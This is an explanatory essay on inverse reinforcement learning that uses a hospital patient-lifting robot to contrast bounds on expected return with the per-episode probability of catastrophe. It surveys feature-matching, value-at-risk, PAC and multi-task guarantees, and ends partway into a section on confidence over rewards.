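# Expected-return bounds and the per-episode probability of catastrophe

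## What do "expected return" and "catastrophe in one episode" mean?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from examples of how they act. Its proposed uses include manufacturing, driving and hospital care, where a skilled person can often show a task more easily than describe it. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives behaviour a numerical score, and a robot can then search for the way of acting that scores best. Researchers have also developed ways to support claims about such a robot's performance, such as "with 95% confidence, its average score is within 0.9 of the best possible". People responsible for safety usually want to know instead how likely a single run of the task is to end in a particular disaster. The average score and the chance of disaster are easy to confuse, partly because both are calculated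 from the same mathematical model.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. We will suppose that nurses supply the demonstrations, and we will use invented numbers for the lift.

### The lift as a decision process

The standard model for a task of this kind is the Markov decision process, which describes the task as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, which here includes the height of the bed, the position of the robot's arms, and the patient's weight and posture. The robot takes an *action*, such as raising its arms by two centimetres, and the world moves to a new state. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state. For example, when the robot rolls forward on a dry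 floor, it nearly always reaches the intended position, but occasionally a wheel slips. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The model also needs a distribution of starting states, since patients and beds differ.

A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions. It may fix one action for each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) also allows policies that give each action a probability in each state. An *episode* is one complete run, here from the robot's arrival at the bedside until the patient is in the chair or has fallen to the floor. The same policy can produce many episodes. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of every action and transition in it.

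After each step the robot collects a *reward*, a number that is high when things go well and negative when they go badly. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the first reward counts, and with γ = 1 all rewards count equally. In a task with no fixed end, a γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite, as long as the rewards are bounded.

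Take a lift of four steps with γ = 0.9. The robot slides its arms under the patient (reward 0), raises the patient but slips and causes a jolt (−2), swings across to the chair (0) and sets the patient down safely (+10). The return is

0 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 10 = −1.8 + 7.29 = 5.49.

Without the jolt it would have been 7.29.

Now suppose that a wheel slips in one lift out of ten and the rest go smoothly. The *expected return* of this policy is the average return over all the episodes it could produce, each weighted by its probability: 0.9 × 7.29 + 0.1 × 5.49 = 7.11, although no single lift earns that amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses separate symbols for the two quantities, *G* for the return of one trajectory, or episode, and *J* for the average return of a policy. A policy that locks the wheels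 while the arms slide in never jolts anyone, so its expected return is 7.29. If no policy does better than that, the first policy's *policy loss* is the difference between the two expected returns, 0.18.

### From the nurse's behaviour to a reward

Engineers can measure how slippery a floor is, but it is much less clear how they should choose the −2 penalty for a jolt. Gammelli and colleagues warn that designing a reward by hand is hard in practice, and that an optimiser may exploit a badly written one in ways nobody wanted. Learning by trial and error is also a problem when the trials involve a patient, because an error can harm them.

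One way around this problem is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to do in each state whatever the nurse did there. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the nurse's objective, in the hope that the objective will still apply where the nurse's exact movements would not, such as on another ward or with a different bed.

The learner is given a Markov decision process with no reward specified and a set of demonstrations, recorded as pairs of states and the actions the nurse took in them. It outputs an *inferred reward*. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), like many other papers, assumes that the learner knows everything about the task except the reward. To keep the problem manageable, researchers often describe each state by a few features, such as the force on the patient's back or the time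 elapsed, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these. The learner then only has to estimate the weights.

The demonstrations do not determine the rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which credits the point to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, lists several reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the nurse's. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy is best. Different motives can also lead to the same act. A nurse who always lowers the bed rail before lifting may be worried about the patient's legs or may just find it quicker. If both motives would lead the nurse to lower the rail in every state, watching cannot show which one the nurse has.

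Potential shaping is a subtler case. It assigns each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), with Φ equal to zero once the episode is over, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. In an episode's discounted return, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state). Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, even though the rewards at each step may be very different from the originals.

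Brown and Niekum fix the scale of the reward by requiring the absolute values of its weights to add up to one. Without a rule like this, a policy loss of 0.18 would be meaningless, because multiplying the reward by 100 would turn it into 18. Even with the rule, infinitely many rewards can lead to the same optimal behaviour.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on where the robot uses the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the usual models of a demonstrator, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned the reward. They also show that nobody can guarantee a safe transfer to a new environment. More varied demonstrations help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on recent proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets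 of transition probabilities can resolve the ambiguity, given a particular model of a noisy expert. For the hospital, that might mean recording the same nurse with two very different beds. The paper's learner chooses which conditions to request demonstrations under, and in experiments it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with.

### A nurse who is usually right

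Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are connected. Most work assumes that the nurse is more likely to take better actions but could take any action, which researchers call softmax, Boltzmann-rational or "noisily optimal" behaviour. A simpler assumption is that the nurse always takes the best action, but nurses make mistakes, for example when they are tired, and a single mistake would then rule out the true reward.

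The formula needs one more quantity. Write *Q\**(*s*, *a*) for the expected return of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. The chance that the nurse picks *a* is

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *Q\**(*s*, *a*)) / Σ_b exp(β *Q\**(*s*, *b*)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions *b* that are available. The number β (beta) measures how reliable the nurse is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches perfect optimality. If a slow lift is worth 7 and a quick one 5, a nurse with β = 1 lifts slowly about 88% of the time. With β = 0.1 the figure is 55%, and with β = 3 it is above 99%. Economists arrived at a closely related rule in their own work on how people choose between options, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out.

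The learner can use this formula to compare candidate rewards. In a simple case there are only two. Under the first, the nurse hardly minds a jolt, and slow and quick lifts are worth the same, so the nurse should choose each half the time. Under the second, the nurse minds a good deal, and the slow lift is worth 2 more. The learner starts by giving the two even odds, then watches five lifts, all slow. The probability of this sequence is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, under the first reward and 0.88⁵, or about 53%, under the second. By Bayes' rule, the second reward now has a probability of about 94%. Realistic problems have far too many candidates to list, but the same principle applies, and the inferred reward is a probability distribution over reward functions.

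The formula contains β and *Q\** only as a product, so doubling all the rewards while halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. Demonstrations therefore can't distinguish a careful nurse with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Bajgar and colleagues assume, as is usual, that β is known. They also observe that the formula depends on rewards only through their average. If the harm from a jolt varies randomly between patients, demonstrations give information only about the mean harm.

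Brown and Niekum cite several studies in which the softmax rule predicted human actions well. But Skalse and Abate note measurable differences between human data and data generated from such rules, and they prove that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. These findings do not really conflict, because a model can be good at predicting which way a nurse will lift and still be badly wrong about how the nurse feels about jolts.

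### Catastrophe as a yes-or-no event

Returns vary by degree, but *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) treats catastrophe as something that either happens in an episode or doesn't. It marks each episode with an indicator *C*, which equals 1 if a catastrophic failure occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as catastrophic. For a simulated humanoid trained to stand, the paper counts any state in which the head is below a fixed height, and for a simulated racing car, it counts any collision with a wall. For the hospital robot, a sensible choice would be the patient falling to the floor during the lift. A jolt takes 2 points off the return but is not a catastrophe under this definition.

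The *per-episode failure probability*, written *p*, is the chance that *C* = 1 in one episode under a given policy. It accounts for every source of randomness, including which patient is in the bed, how the floor and wheels behave, and any randomness in the policy itself. One of the trained humanoids fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so its *p* is roughly 0.000009.

The probability *p* is also an average. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) writes the failure probability as the expected value of an indicator, which is always 0 or 1, so its average is the share of ones. Expected return instead averages the total points from each episode. Defining *p* therefore doesn't require deciding how many points to deduct for a fall.

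Because *p* is an average over starting conditions, it can be low even when the risk is much higher under some conditions than others. Suppose one patient in fifty is heavy, and the robot drops heavy patients in one lift out of twenty but never drops anyone else. Then *p* is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. On a ward with 20 lifts a day, a patient falls every 50 days on average, and it is always a heavy patient. The value of *p* also depends on the mix of patients. If the robot moves to a ward where heavy patients are twice as common, *p* doubles, although the policy has not changed.

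### Chance and ignorance

How well the next lift will go may be uncertain for two different reasons. A wheel may slip, or the robot may be wrong about how much the nurse minds a jolt.

These are usually called *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the events themselves, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains them with a biased coin. Someone who does not know the bias can reduce their epistemic uncertainty by flipping the coin many times, but the next flip is still just as random. Similarly, after five slow lifts the hospital robot gave 94% probability to the reward under which the nurse minds jolts, and after ten it would give more than 99%, but the wheel still slips in one lift out of ten. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023)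 notes more generally that outcomes vary from episode to episode even for someone who knows the decision process perfectly.

A robot may also not know the transition probabilities, for example because it doesn't know how slippery a floor is. Much of the work on inferred rewards assumes that these probabilities are known, so that only the reward is uncertain. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) contrast methods that deal with the risk from random transitions with their own, which deals with the risk of having inferred the wrong reward. They see no obvious way to adapt the other methods to that second risk.

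A percentage in a certificate could refer to either kind of uncertainty, so the issuer has to say which. Bajgar and colleagues call a policy reliable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return is within ε of the best possible. The probability is over the rewards that remain plausible after the demonstrations, while the expected return averages over starting states and transitions. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.9, a hospital might receive a certificate stating 95% confidence that the expected return is within 0.9 of the best possible. The 95% refers to uncertainty about what the nurse wants, and the chance of a wheel slipping affects only the average. In the statement "in 95% of lifts the return is at least 5", the reward is fixed and the 95% is a share of lifts. "The patient falls in fewer than one lift in 100,000" is a statement about *p*, which someone could check without knowing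 the nurse's reward.

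## What does a high-confidence bound on an inferred reward certify?

Nobody can calculate the robot's policy loss directly, because that would require knowing the nurse's true reward. Some researchers instead show that the robot earns nearly as much as the nurse under every reward of a certain form. Others calculate the loss under many rewards that fit the demonstrations and report a value that few of those losses exceed. Both approaches produce bounds stated "with 95% confidence", but the 95% means something different in each.

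### Matching the nurse's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving as a motivating example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else, and they doubted they could specify the right weights even though they knew how to drive. They assumed only that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and looked for a policy that would do about as well as the expert whatever the weights were.

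Let φ(*s*) be the list of *k* feature values in state *s*, each between 0 and 1. Let *w* be the list of weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The reward is

R(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*) = w₁φ₁(*s*) + … + w_kφ_k(*s*).

For a policy π, add up the discounted features over an episode, then average over all the episodes the policy could produce. The result is the policy's *feature expectations*:

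μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The weights are the same at every step of every episode, so they factor out of the average, and the expected return of π is just *w* · μ(π). The gap between robot and nurse is then

|*w* · μ(robot) − *w* · μ(nurse)| ≤ ‖*w*‖₂ × ‖μ(robot) − μ(nurse)‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(robot) − μ(nurse)‖₂,

where ‖ ‖₂ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of squares. The left-hand inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The other holds because the length of *w* is never more than the sum of its absolute values, which is at most 1.

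Suppose the two features of a lift are the pressure on the patient's back and the tilt of the patient's body. The nurse's feature expectations are 1.20 and 0.50, and the robot's are 1.23 and 0.54. The differences are 0.03 and 0.04, so the distance is 0.05. The robot's expected return is therefore within 0.05 of the nurse's for any permitted weights. Brown and Niekum give a slightly tighter bound, in which the worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the largest difference, giving 0.04 here.

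This argument doesn't require identifying the true reward, so it holds even when the demonstrations are consistent with many rewards. Gammelli and colleagues still use the same inequality as the basis for their account of apprenticeship learning in their 2026 textbook. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the chosen features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

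To find a matching policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin is at most ε. The robot can then mix the collected policies by picking one at random before each episode and following it to the end. A mixture of a policy that presses too hard and one that presses too lightly can match the nurse's average pressure exactly. The guarantee for the mixture therefore averages over the choice of policy as well as over patients and wheel slips.

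Confidence levels come in because the nurse's feature expectations are themselves unknown, and the learner has to estimate them from *m* recorded episodes. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's expected return is no more than ε below the expert's if

*m* ≥ (2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2*k*/δ).

The probability is over which episodes the hospital recorded. If the hospital repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh recordings, at most a fraction δ of the resulting policies would miss the target. The calculation doesn't treat any reward as more probable than another, and the guarantee covers all the permitted weights at once.

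Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. They point out that matching ties the learner to the expert in both directions, so a clumsy expert produces a clumsy robot. If engineers know whether each feature is good or bad, the game can produce a policy that beats the expert under any weights with those signs. Their sample bound, when the other calculations are exact, is

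*m* ≥ (18 / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2*k*/δ).

This formula replaces the factor of *k* in the earlier one with 9, so it gives a lower number whenever there are more than nine features. With 20 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 12,000 demonstrations instead of 27,000, though few hospitals would record even 12,000.

### Sorting the plausible losses

Feature matching guards against every permitted reward, including ones that the demonstrations make very unlikely, such as a reward for jolting the patient. Brown and Niekum focus on rewards that are plausible given what the nurse did. Their method bounds the policy loss of any fixed policy, learned or written by hand, in four steps.

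1. Draw *N* reward functions from the probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations. The computer does this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible weights that spends more time on weights that explain the demonstrations well.
2. For each sampled reward, calculate the best possible expected return and the expected return of the policy under test. Subtract to get a policy loss.
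3. Sort the *N* losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss in position *k* of the sorted list, where *k* now stands for a position instead of a number of features:

*k* = ⌈*N*α + *z*√(*N*α(1 − α)) − ½⌉.

The brackets mean "round up". A standard normal variable is below *z* with probability 1 − δ, so *z* is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The method targets the α-*quantile* of the loss, called *value-at-risk* in finance. The loss is at or below this value with probability α.

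With *N* = 1,000 and α = 0.95, the method reports the 961st smallest loss rather than the 950th, because a random sample may contain too few of the bad rewards, which would make the 950th loss too low. The number of sampled losses below the true quantile varies around 950 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 6.89. Moving up the list by 1.645 standard deviations, or 11.34 places, prevents an underestimate 95% of the time. The formula gives 950 + 11.34 − 0.5 = 960.84, which rounds up to 961.

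This certificate contains two largely unrelated figures of 95%. The value α = 0.95 concerns what the nurse wants. The plausible rewards under which the loss stays below the quantile have a total probability of 95%. The value 1 − δ = 0.95 concerns chance error in the computer's sampling, which a longer run reduces. With 100,000 samples, *k* is 95,113, so the extra margin shrinks from about 1.1% of the list to about 0.1%. Only further demonstrations or other evidence can reduce the uncertainty about what the nurse wants.

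Each of the 1,000 losses is a difference between two expected returns, so the averaging over patients, starting positions and wheel slips comes before the sorting. None of the losses is the outcome of a single lift. Even the 961st loss, which comes from an unfavourable guess about the reward, measures average performance under that guess.

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 randomly generated 9-by-9 grid worlds. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and the true reward gave each type a random weight. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The discount factor was 0.9, and each demonstration followed an optimal policy for 100 steps. They compared their bound with the older one on policies produced by Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The table gives the average bound on policy loss for each method.

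| Bound (95% confidence) | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk, α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Value-at-risk, α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. It is even less useful than the table suggests. The weights' absolute values add up to one, so no two terrain types differ in reward by more than 1, and with γ = 0.9 no policy can lose more than 10. A bound of 142.59 therefore rules out nothing, and it takes about 200 demonstrations before it drops below 10. (The formula in the paper's appendix gives about 102 for the stated settings instead of 142.59, which makes no difference to this conclusion.)

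The 98% calls for caution because the test closely matched the method's assumptions. The true weights came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumed before seeing any demonstrations, and the demonstrator behaved almost exactly as the method assumed. When the demonstrator made random moves and the method assumed it was more reliable than it was, the bound was often too low. The choice of policy mattered less. After nine demonstrations, the bounds still held more than 95% of the time for policies that took the wrong action in over three quarters of the cells.

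This was an advance because it gives a hospital a usable bound on how much it loses on average by using the robot's policy instead of the best possible one, which may be better than the nurse's. The bound needs very few demonstrations, and they can be incomplete or imperfect. The main drawback is computing time, because the random walk requires solving the whole decision process again for each reward.

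Value-at-risk ignores how large the losses are beyond the quantile. Two policies could both have a bound of 0.9 even if, under the remaining 5% of rewards, one loses 1 and the other loses 8. Brown and Niekum suggest replacing it with *conditional value-at-risk*, which averages over that tail. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies to maximise their average expected return over the worst 10% of plausible rewards. The policy that was best under the true reward did poorly on this measure because it did nothing to avoid states whose reward was still uncertain. Since the tail again consists of rewards rather than episodes, a policy could do well on this measure and still have some terrible episodes, as long as they were rare enough to have little effect on its averages.

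### "Probably approximately correct" policies

The standard that Bajgar and colleagues set for a reliable policy is a requirement of the same kind. To write it as a formula, let J_r(π) be the expected return of π under reward *r*, and J_r\* the best possible expected return under that reward. A policy is ε-δ *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, if

P( J_r\* − J_r(π) ≥ ε | demonstrations ) ≤ δ.

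As before, the probability is over plausible rewards, and each expected return is an average over episodes. "Approximately" refers to the tolerated loss ε, and "probably" refers to the small probability δ that the policy loses more than ε under the true reward.

For ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this is nearly the same as requiring the 95% value-at-risk of the policy loss to be at most 0.9. But two certificates with δ = 0.05 can mean very different things, because Brown and Niekum use δ for the chance that the computer drew an unlucky sample of rewards, while Bajgar and colleagues use it for the probability of having misunderstood the nurse badly enough to matter.

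Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed when the expert makes mistakes and the learner chooses where to ask for help. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is more than a trillion. In experiments on a grid with 100 states, a variant of their method met the ε = δ = 0.1 standard after about 50 demonstrated actions. The certificate doesn't depend on the limit, because the learner can estimate the probability in the definition from its current distribution over rewards and stop when that probability is small enough.

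### Guarantees for tasks the robot has not met

All these calculations assume the robot will work under the conditions they model. But a hospital group might test a robot on some of its wards and want to know how it will do on the others. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) address this kind of question in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They assume someone can score each trial, instead of inferring a reward. They would treat each ward as a separate task drawn at random from an unknown distribution.

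Write J_M(π) for the policy's expected performance on task *M*, and let *B* be the lowest acceptable level. The paper defines *safety* as the probability that a newly drawn task satisfies J_M(π) ≥ *B*. Its certificate has the form

P( safety ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over the data, which consist of the tasks the testers happened to draw and the outcomes of the trials. The probability inside the definition of safety is over future tasks. Within each task, J_M(π) is still an average over episodes.

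For each sampled task, the method first uses the trials to find a level that the policy's true average very probably exceeds. It then counts how many of these levels fall below *B* and uses the count to calculate an upper limit on the share of all tasks where the policy is inadequate. The calculation allows for a few of the individual estimates being wrong. In one example, a robot has to take five steps and slips with probability *q* at each, so its chance of success is (1 − *q*)⁵. Each task has a different *q*. The paper's certificate for this example uses 250 sampled tasks with 1,000 trials on each.

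With the confidence settings from the paper's main experiments, a robot that clears the threshold on all 250 sampled tasks gets a certificate for only about 94% of future tasks. Better scores on those 250 tasks can't raise this figure, because the remaining doubt concerns tasks that weren't sampled.

The method can also bound the probability of failure directly. If a trial scores 1 for a safe lift and 0 for a fall, J_M(π) is the probability of a safe lift. With *B* = 0.999, the certificate then means that the per-episode failure probability *p* is at most one in a thousand on, say, 94% of wards. This works because the testers defined and counted the failures themselves instead of using an inferred reward.

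Schnitzer and colleagues contrast their certificate with a next-episode guarantee, which concerns the probability that a single random episode on a random task scores above a threshold. They recommend the average-based certificate for a warehouse robot that may slip occasionally as long as its long-run output is good enough. They recommend the next-episode guarantee for settings where even one failure is unacceptable, such as medical decisions. Lifting a patient is much closer to the medical case than to the warehouse. The next-episode guarantee uses tests less efficiently, because repeated trials on one ward are not independent samples of wards, so the standard calculation can use only one trial from each.

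### Faster learning rates

In older results on how many demonstrations a learner needs, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate of 1/*n* for rewards that are weighted sums of features, once *n* is large enough. Its method favours some randomness in the learned policy, which gives the policy a softmax form.

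The 1/*n* rate applies to the squared error in the weights and to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the nurse's and the robot's distributions over whole episodes. This divergence is zero if the two policies produce the same episodes with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. If no permitted reward reproduces the nurse's behaviour, the divergence levels off above zero as *n* grows. As in Abbeel and Ng's theorem, the confidence level is the probability that the bound holds over the random draw of demonstrations. The paper's direct bound on the gap in expected return shrinks only as 1/√*n*.

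Related papers bound similar quantities. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the divergence between the estimated policy and the expert's. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives a guarantee for an equal mixture of policies, each trained against a reward chosen to expose how it differs from the expert. Villin and colleagues derive confidence regions for the reward's weights as demonstrations arrive from different environments.

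A limit on the divergence between episode distributions is more informative about accidents than a limit on expected return, because it constrains the probability of every event, including a fall. If the nurse never drops a patient and the divergence is *D*, a standard inequality limits the robot's probability of a fall to *p* ≤ 1 − e^(−*D*), which is slightly less than *D* when *D* is small. A divergence of 0.001 would limit that probability to about one in a thousand per lift.

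Making *D* much smaller takes many more demonstrations. In the most favourable case, *D* shrinks roughly as the number of weights divided by *n*. Ignoring constants, ten weights and a target of one fall in 100,000 lifts would require around a million demonstrations. This case also requires some permitted reward to reproduce the nurse's behaviour exactly. A softmax policy gives every available action some probability, so if a wrong action can drop a patient, the policy cannot exactly reproduce a nurse who never takes that action.

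The table sets out what each guarantee limits, what its probability refers to and what it assumes.

| Guarantee | Quantity bounded | What the probability is over | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching, Abbeel and Ng | Gap in expected return between robot and expert | Which demonstrations the learner received | Reward is a weighted sum of known features; known transitions |
| Game-based learning, Syed and Schapire | Shortfall in expected return compared with the expert | Which demonstrations the learner received | As above, plus the sign of each feature |
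| Value-at-risk, Brown and Niekum | α-quantile of policy loss | α: plausible rewards; 1 − δ: the computer's random sampling | Softmax demonstrator of known reliability; a prior over weights; known transitions |
| PAC policy, Bajgar and colleagues | Policy loss | Plausible rewards | Softmax demonstrator of known reliability; a prior over rewards; known transitions |
| New tasks, Schnitzer and colleagues | Share of tasks on which average performance reaches *B* | Which tasks the testers drew and how the trials went | Future tasks come from the same distribution; someone can score each trial |
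| Fast rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Divergence between the expert's episodes and the robot's; error in the weights | Which demonstrations the learner received | Reward is a weighted sum of known features; demonstrations can identify the weights; enough demonstrations |

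## Why can a policy that meets the bound still fail severely?

Most of these guarantees bound the average return under a reward that nobody knows for certain. Averaging and uncertainty about the reward can each hide a severe failure. To look at averaging alone, suppose first that the hospital knows the true reward exactly, including the number of points deducted for a fall.

### Three policies with the same average

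Let the best possible expected return be 10, and let three policies all achieve it.

| Policy | Ordinary episodes | Catastrophic episodes | *p* | Expected return | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Return 10, always | None | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | Return 10.2, in 999 of 1,000 | Return −189.8, in 1 of 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0 |
| C | Return 12, in 9 of 10 | Return −8, in 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |

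B's average is 0.999 × 10.2 + 0.001 × (−189.8) = 10.1898 − 0.1898 = 10, and C's is 10.8 − 0.8 = 10. All three would receive a perfect certificate at any confidence level. At 20 lifts a day, B has a catastrophe about once every 50 days and C has two a day.

A learner that maximises expected return has no reason to choose A. If B's ordinary episodes returned 10.21 instead of 10.2, B would be the best policy and A would have a small policy loss. Testing might not reveal B's catastrophes either. About nine in ten runs of 100 episodes contain no catastrophe, and the average return in those runs is 10.2, which is higher than the best possible policy's expected return. Uesato and colleagues also argue that the standard way of evaluating agents can miss failures entirely.

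*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that two actions can have the same expected return and very different risk profiles, and *R2L* (2025) warns that maximising the average can produce policies that are "highly unreliable in practice". *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of training a planner for spacecraft inspections. A planner trained only for expected return lost the mission, meaning its return fell below zero, in 12.9% of simulated runs. A planner trained with a penalty on variance lost it in 7.5%, and its worst return over 12,000 evaluations was −14.8 instead of −22.6. Its expected return was about a quarter lower, however, so the planner that loses more missions would do better on a certificate based on policy loss.

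The evidence is weaker for policies learned from demonstrations. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) studied a method that trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the expert's. Judged by average cost over the worst tenth of episodes, the learned policies did worse than the expert on four of five simulated control tasks and better on the other, a walking task. Each figure came from 50 episodes, so it rests on only about five. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) reports using the same implementation without seeing such poor results. It says this is to be expected because the simulators were deterministic and the policy was the only source of randomness. The disagreement doesn't affect the arithmetic of A, B and C, but it suggests that the gap between average cost and cost in the worst episodes depends a good deal on how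 random the environment is.

Arguably, nothing is wrong with B if the reward captures what people want, including their attitude to gambles. In that case, an extra 0.2 points the rest of the time makes up for one chance in 1,000 of −189.8, and people should be indifferent between A and B. But a hospital that requires *p* to be below one in 100,000 is limiting falls regardless of what the robot achieves in its other lifts, and B's *p* is 100 times that limit.

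Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to judging an agent against the best policy. An agent that falls short of the optimum may still do a lot of good, so a shortfall cannot distinguish a mediocre result from a disastrous one. They propose comparing the agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Performance below that baseline is harmful, and it is more catastrophic the closer it falls to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up only slightly below the baseline. This scale is better for judging outcomes, but they still measure performance by expected return, so A and B would receive the same grade.

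### What a bound on the average implies about *p*

With a known reward, a limit on policy loss does imply some limit on *p*. Write V\* for the best possible expected return and ε for the certified limit on policy loss. We need two more numbers. Suppose that every catastrophic episode has a return at least *H* below V\*, and that no other episode has a return more than *G* above V\*. The policy's expected return is at least V\* − ε, by the certificate. It is also at most what the policy would earn if every catastrophe were as mild as *H* allows and every other episode as good as *G* allows:

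V\* − ε ≤ *p*(V\* − *H*) + (1 − *p*)(V\* + *G*) = V\* + *G* − *p*(*H* + *G*).

Rearranging gives

*p* ≤ (ε + *G*) / (*H* + *G*).

For B, *H* is 199.8 and *G* is 0.2, so with ε = 0 the limit is 0.2/200 = 0.001, which equals B's failure probability. For C, *H* is 18 and *G* is 2, so the limit is 2/20 = 0.1, which also equals C's failure probability. Since real policies reach the limit, nobody can derive a lower one from these numbers alone.

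At ε = 0 the limit becomes *G*/(*H* + *G*), which is zero only if *G* is zero. If some episodes can do better than V\*, they can offset catastrophes in the average, so a policy with no loss can have a positive *p*.

In the four-step lift from earlier, a smooth lift earns 7.29, the highest possible return, and the best policy always achieves it. So *G* = 0 and the limit simplifies to *p* ≤ ε/*H*. The policy whose wheel slips in one lift out of ten had a loss of 0.18. If a lift that ends in a fall had a return of −100, *H* would be 107.29 and the limit on *p* would be 0.0017, or one fall in about 600 lifts. That policy never dropped anyone, because its whole loss came from jolts. But a second policy that never jolted the patient and had one fall in 600 lifts would have almost the same loss.

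Using the inequality requires knowing *H* and *G* under the true reward, and both are harder to determine than they look. *H* depends on the mildest catastrophe, including any reward the robot earned before it and could still earn afterwards. Discounting can make *H* smaller still. With γ = 0.9, a penalty counts for 12% of its full value at step 20 and about 0.5% at step 50, so *H* may be close to zero if the patient can fall late in a long episode. *G* depends on luck as well as skill. If light patients are easier to lift than heavy ones, the return from lifting a light patient may exceed V\* by several points even under a perfectly safe policy.

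The limit is also too loose to be useful to a safety engineer unless *H* is very large relative to ε. With ε = 0.9 and *G* = 0, showing that *p* is at most one in 100,000 requires *H* to be at least 90,000 points. The usual way of scaling inferred rewards rules out such a large *H*. In the grid worlds where Brown and Niekum tested their bound, no policy could lose more than 10 points. If a catastrophe there lost the full 10 points and *G* were zero, the average bound of 0.94 after one demonstration would limit *p* to 9.4%, and the bound of 0.13 after nine demonstrations would limit it to 1.3%.

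### Confidence over rewards and frequency over episodes

If we no longer assume that the hospital knows the reward, the 95% in the certificate still refers to the plausible rewards, not to the share of lifts that go well.

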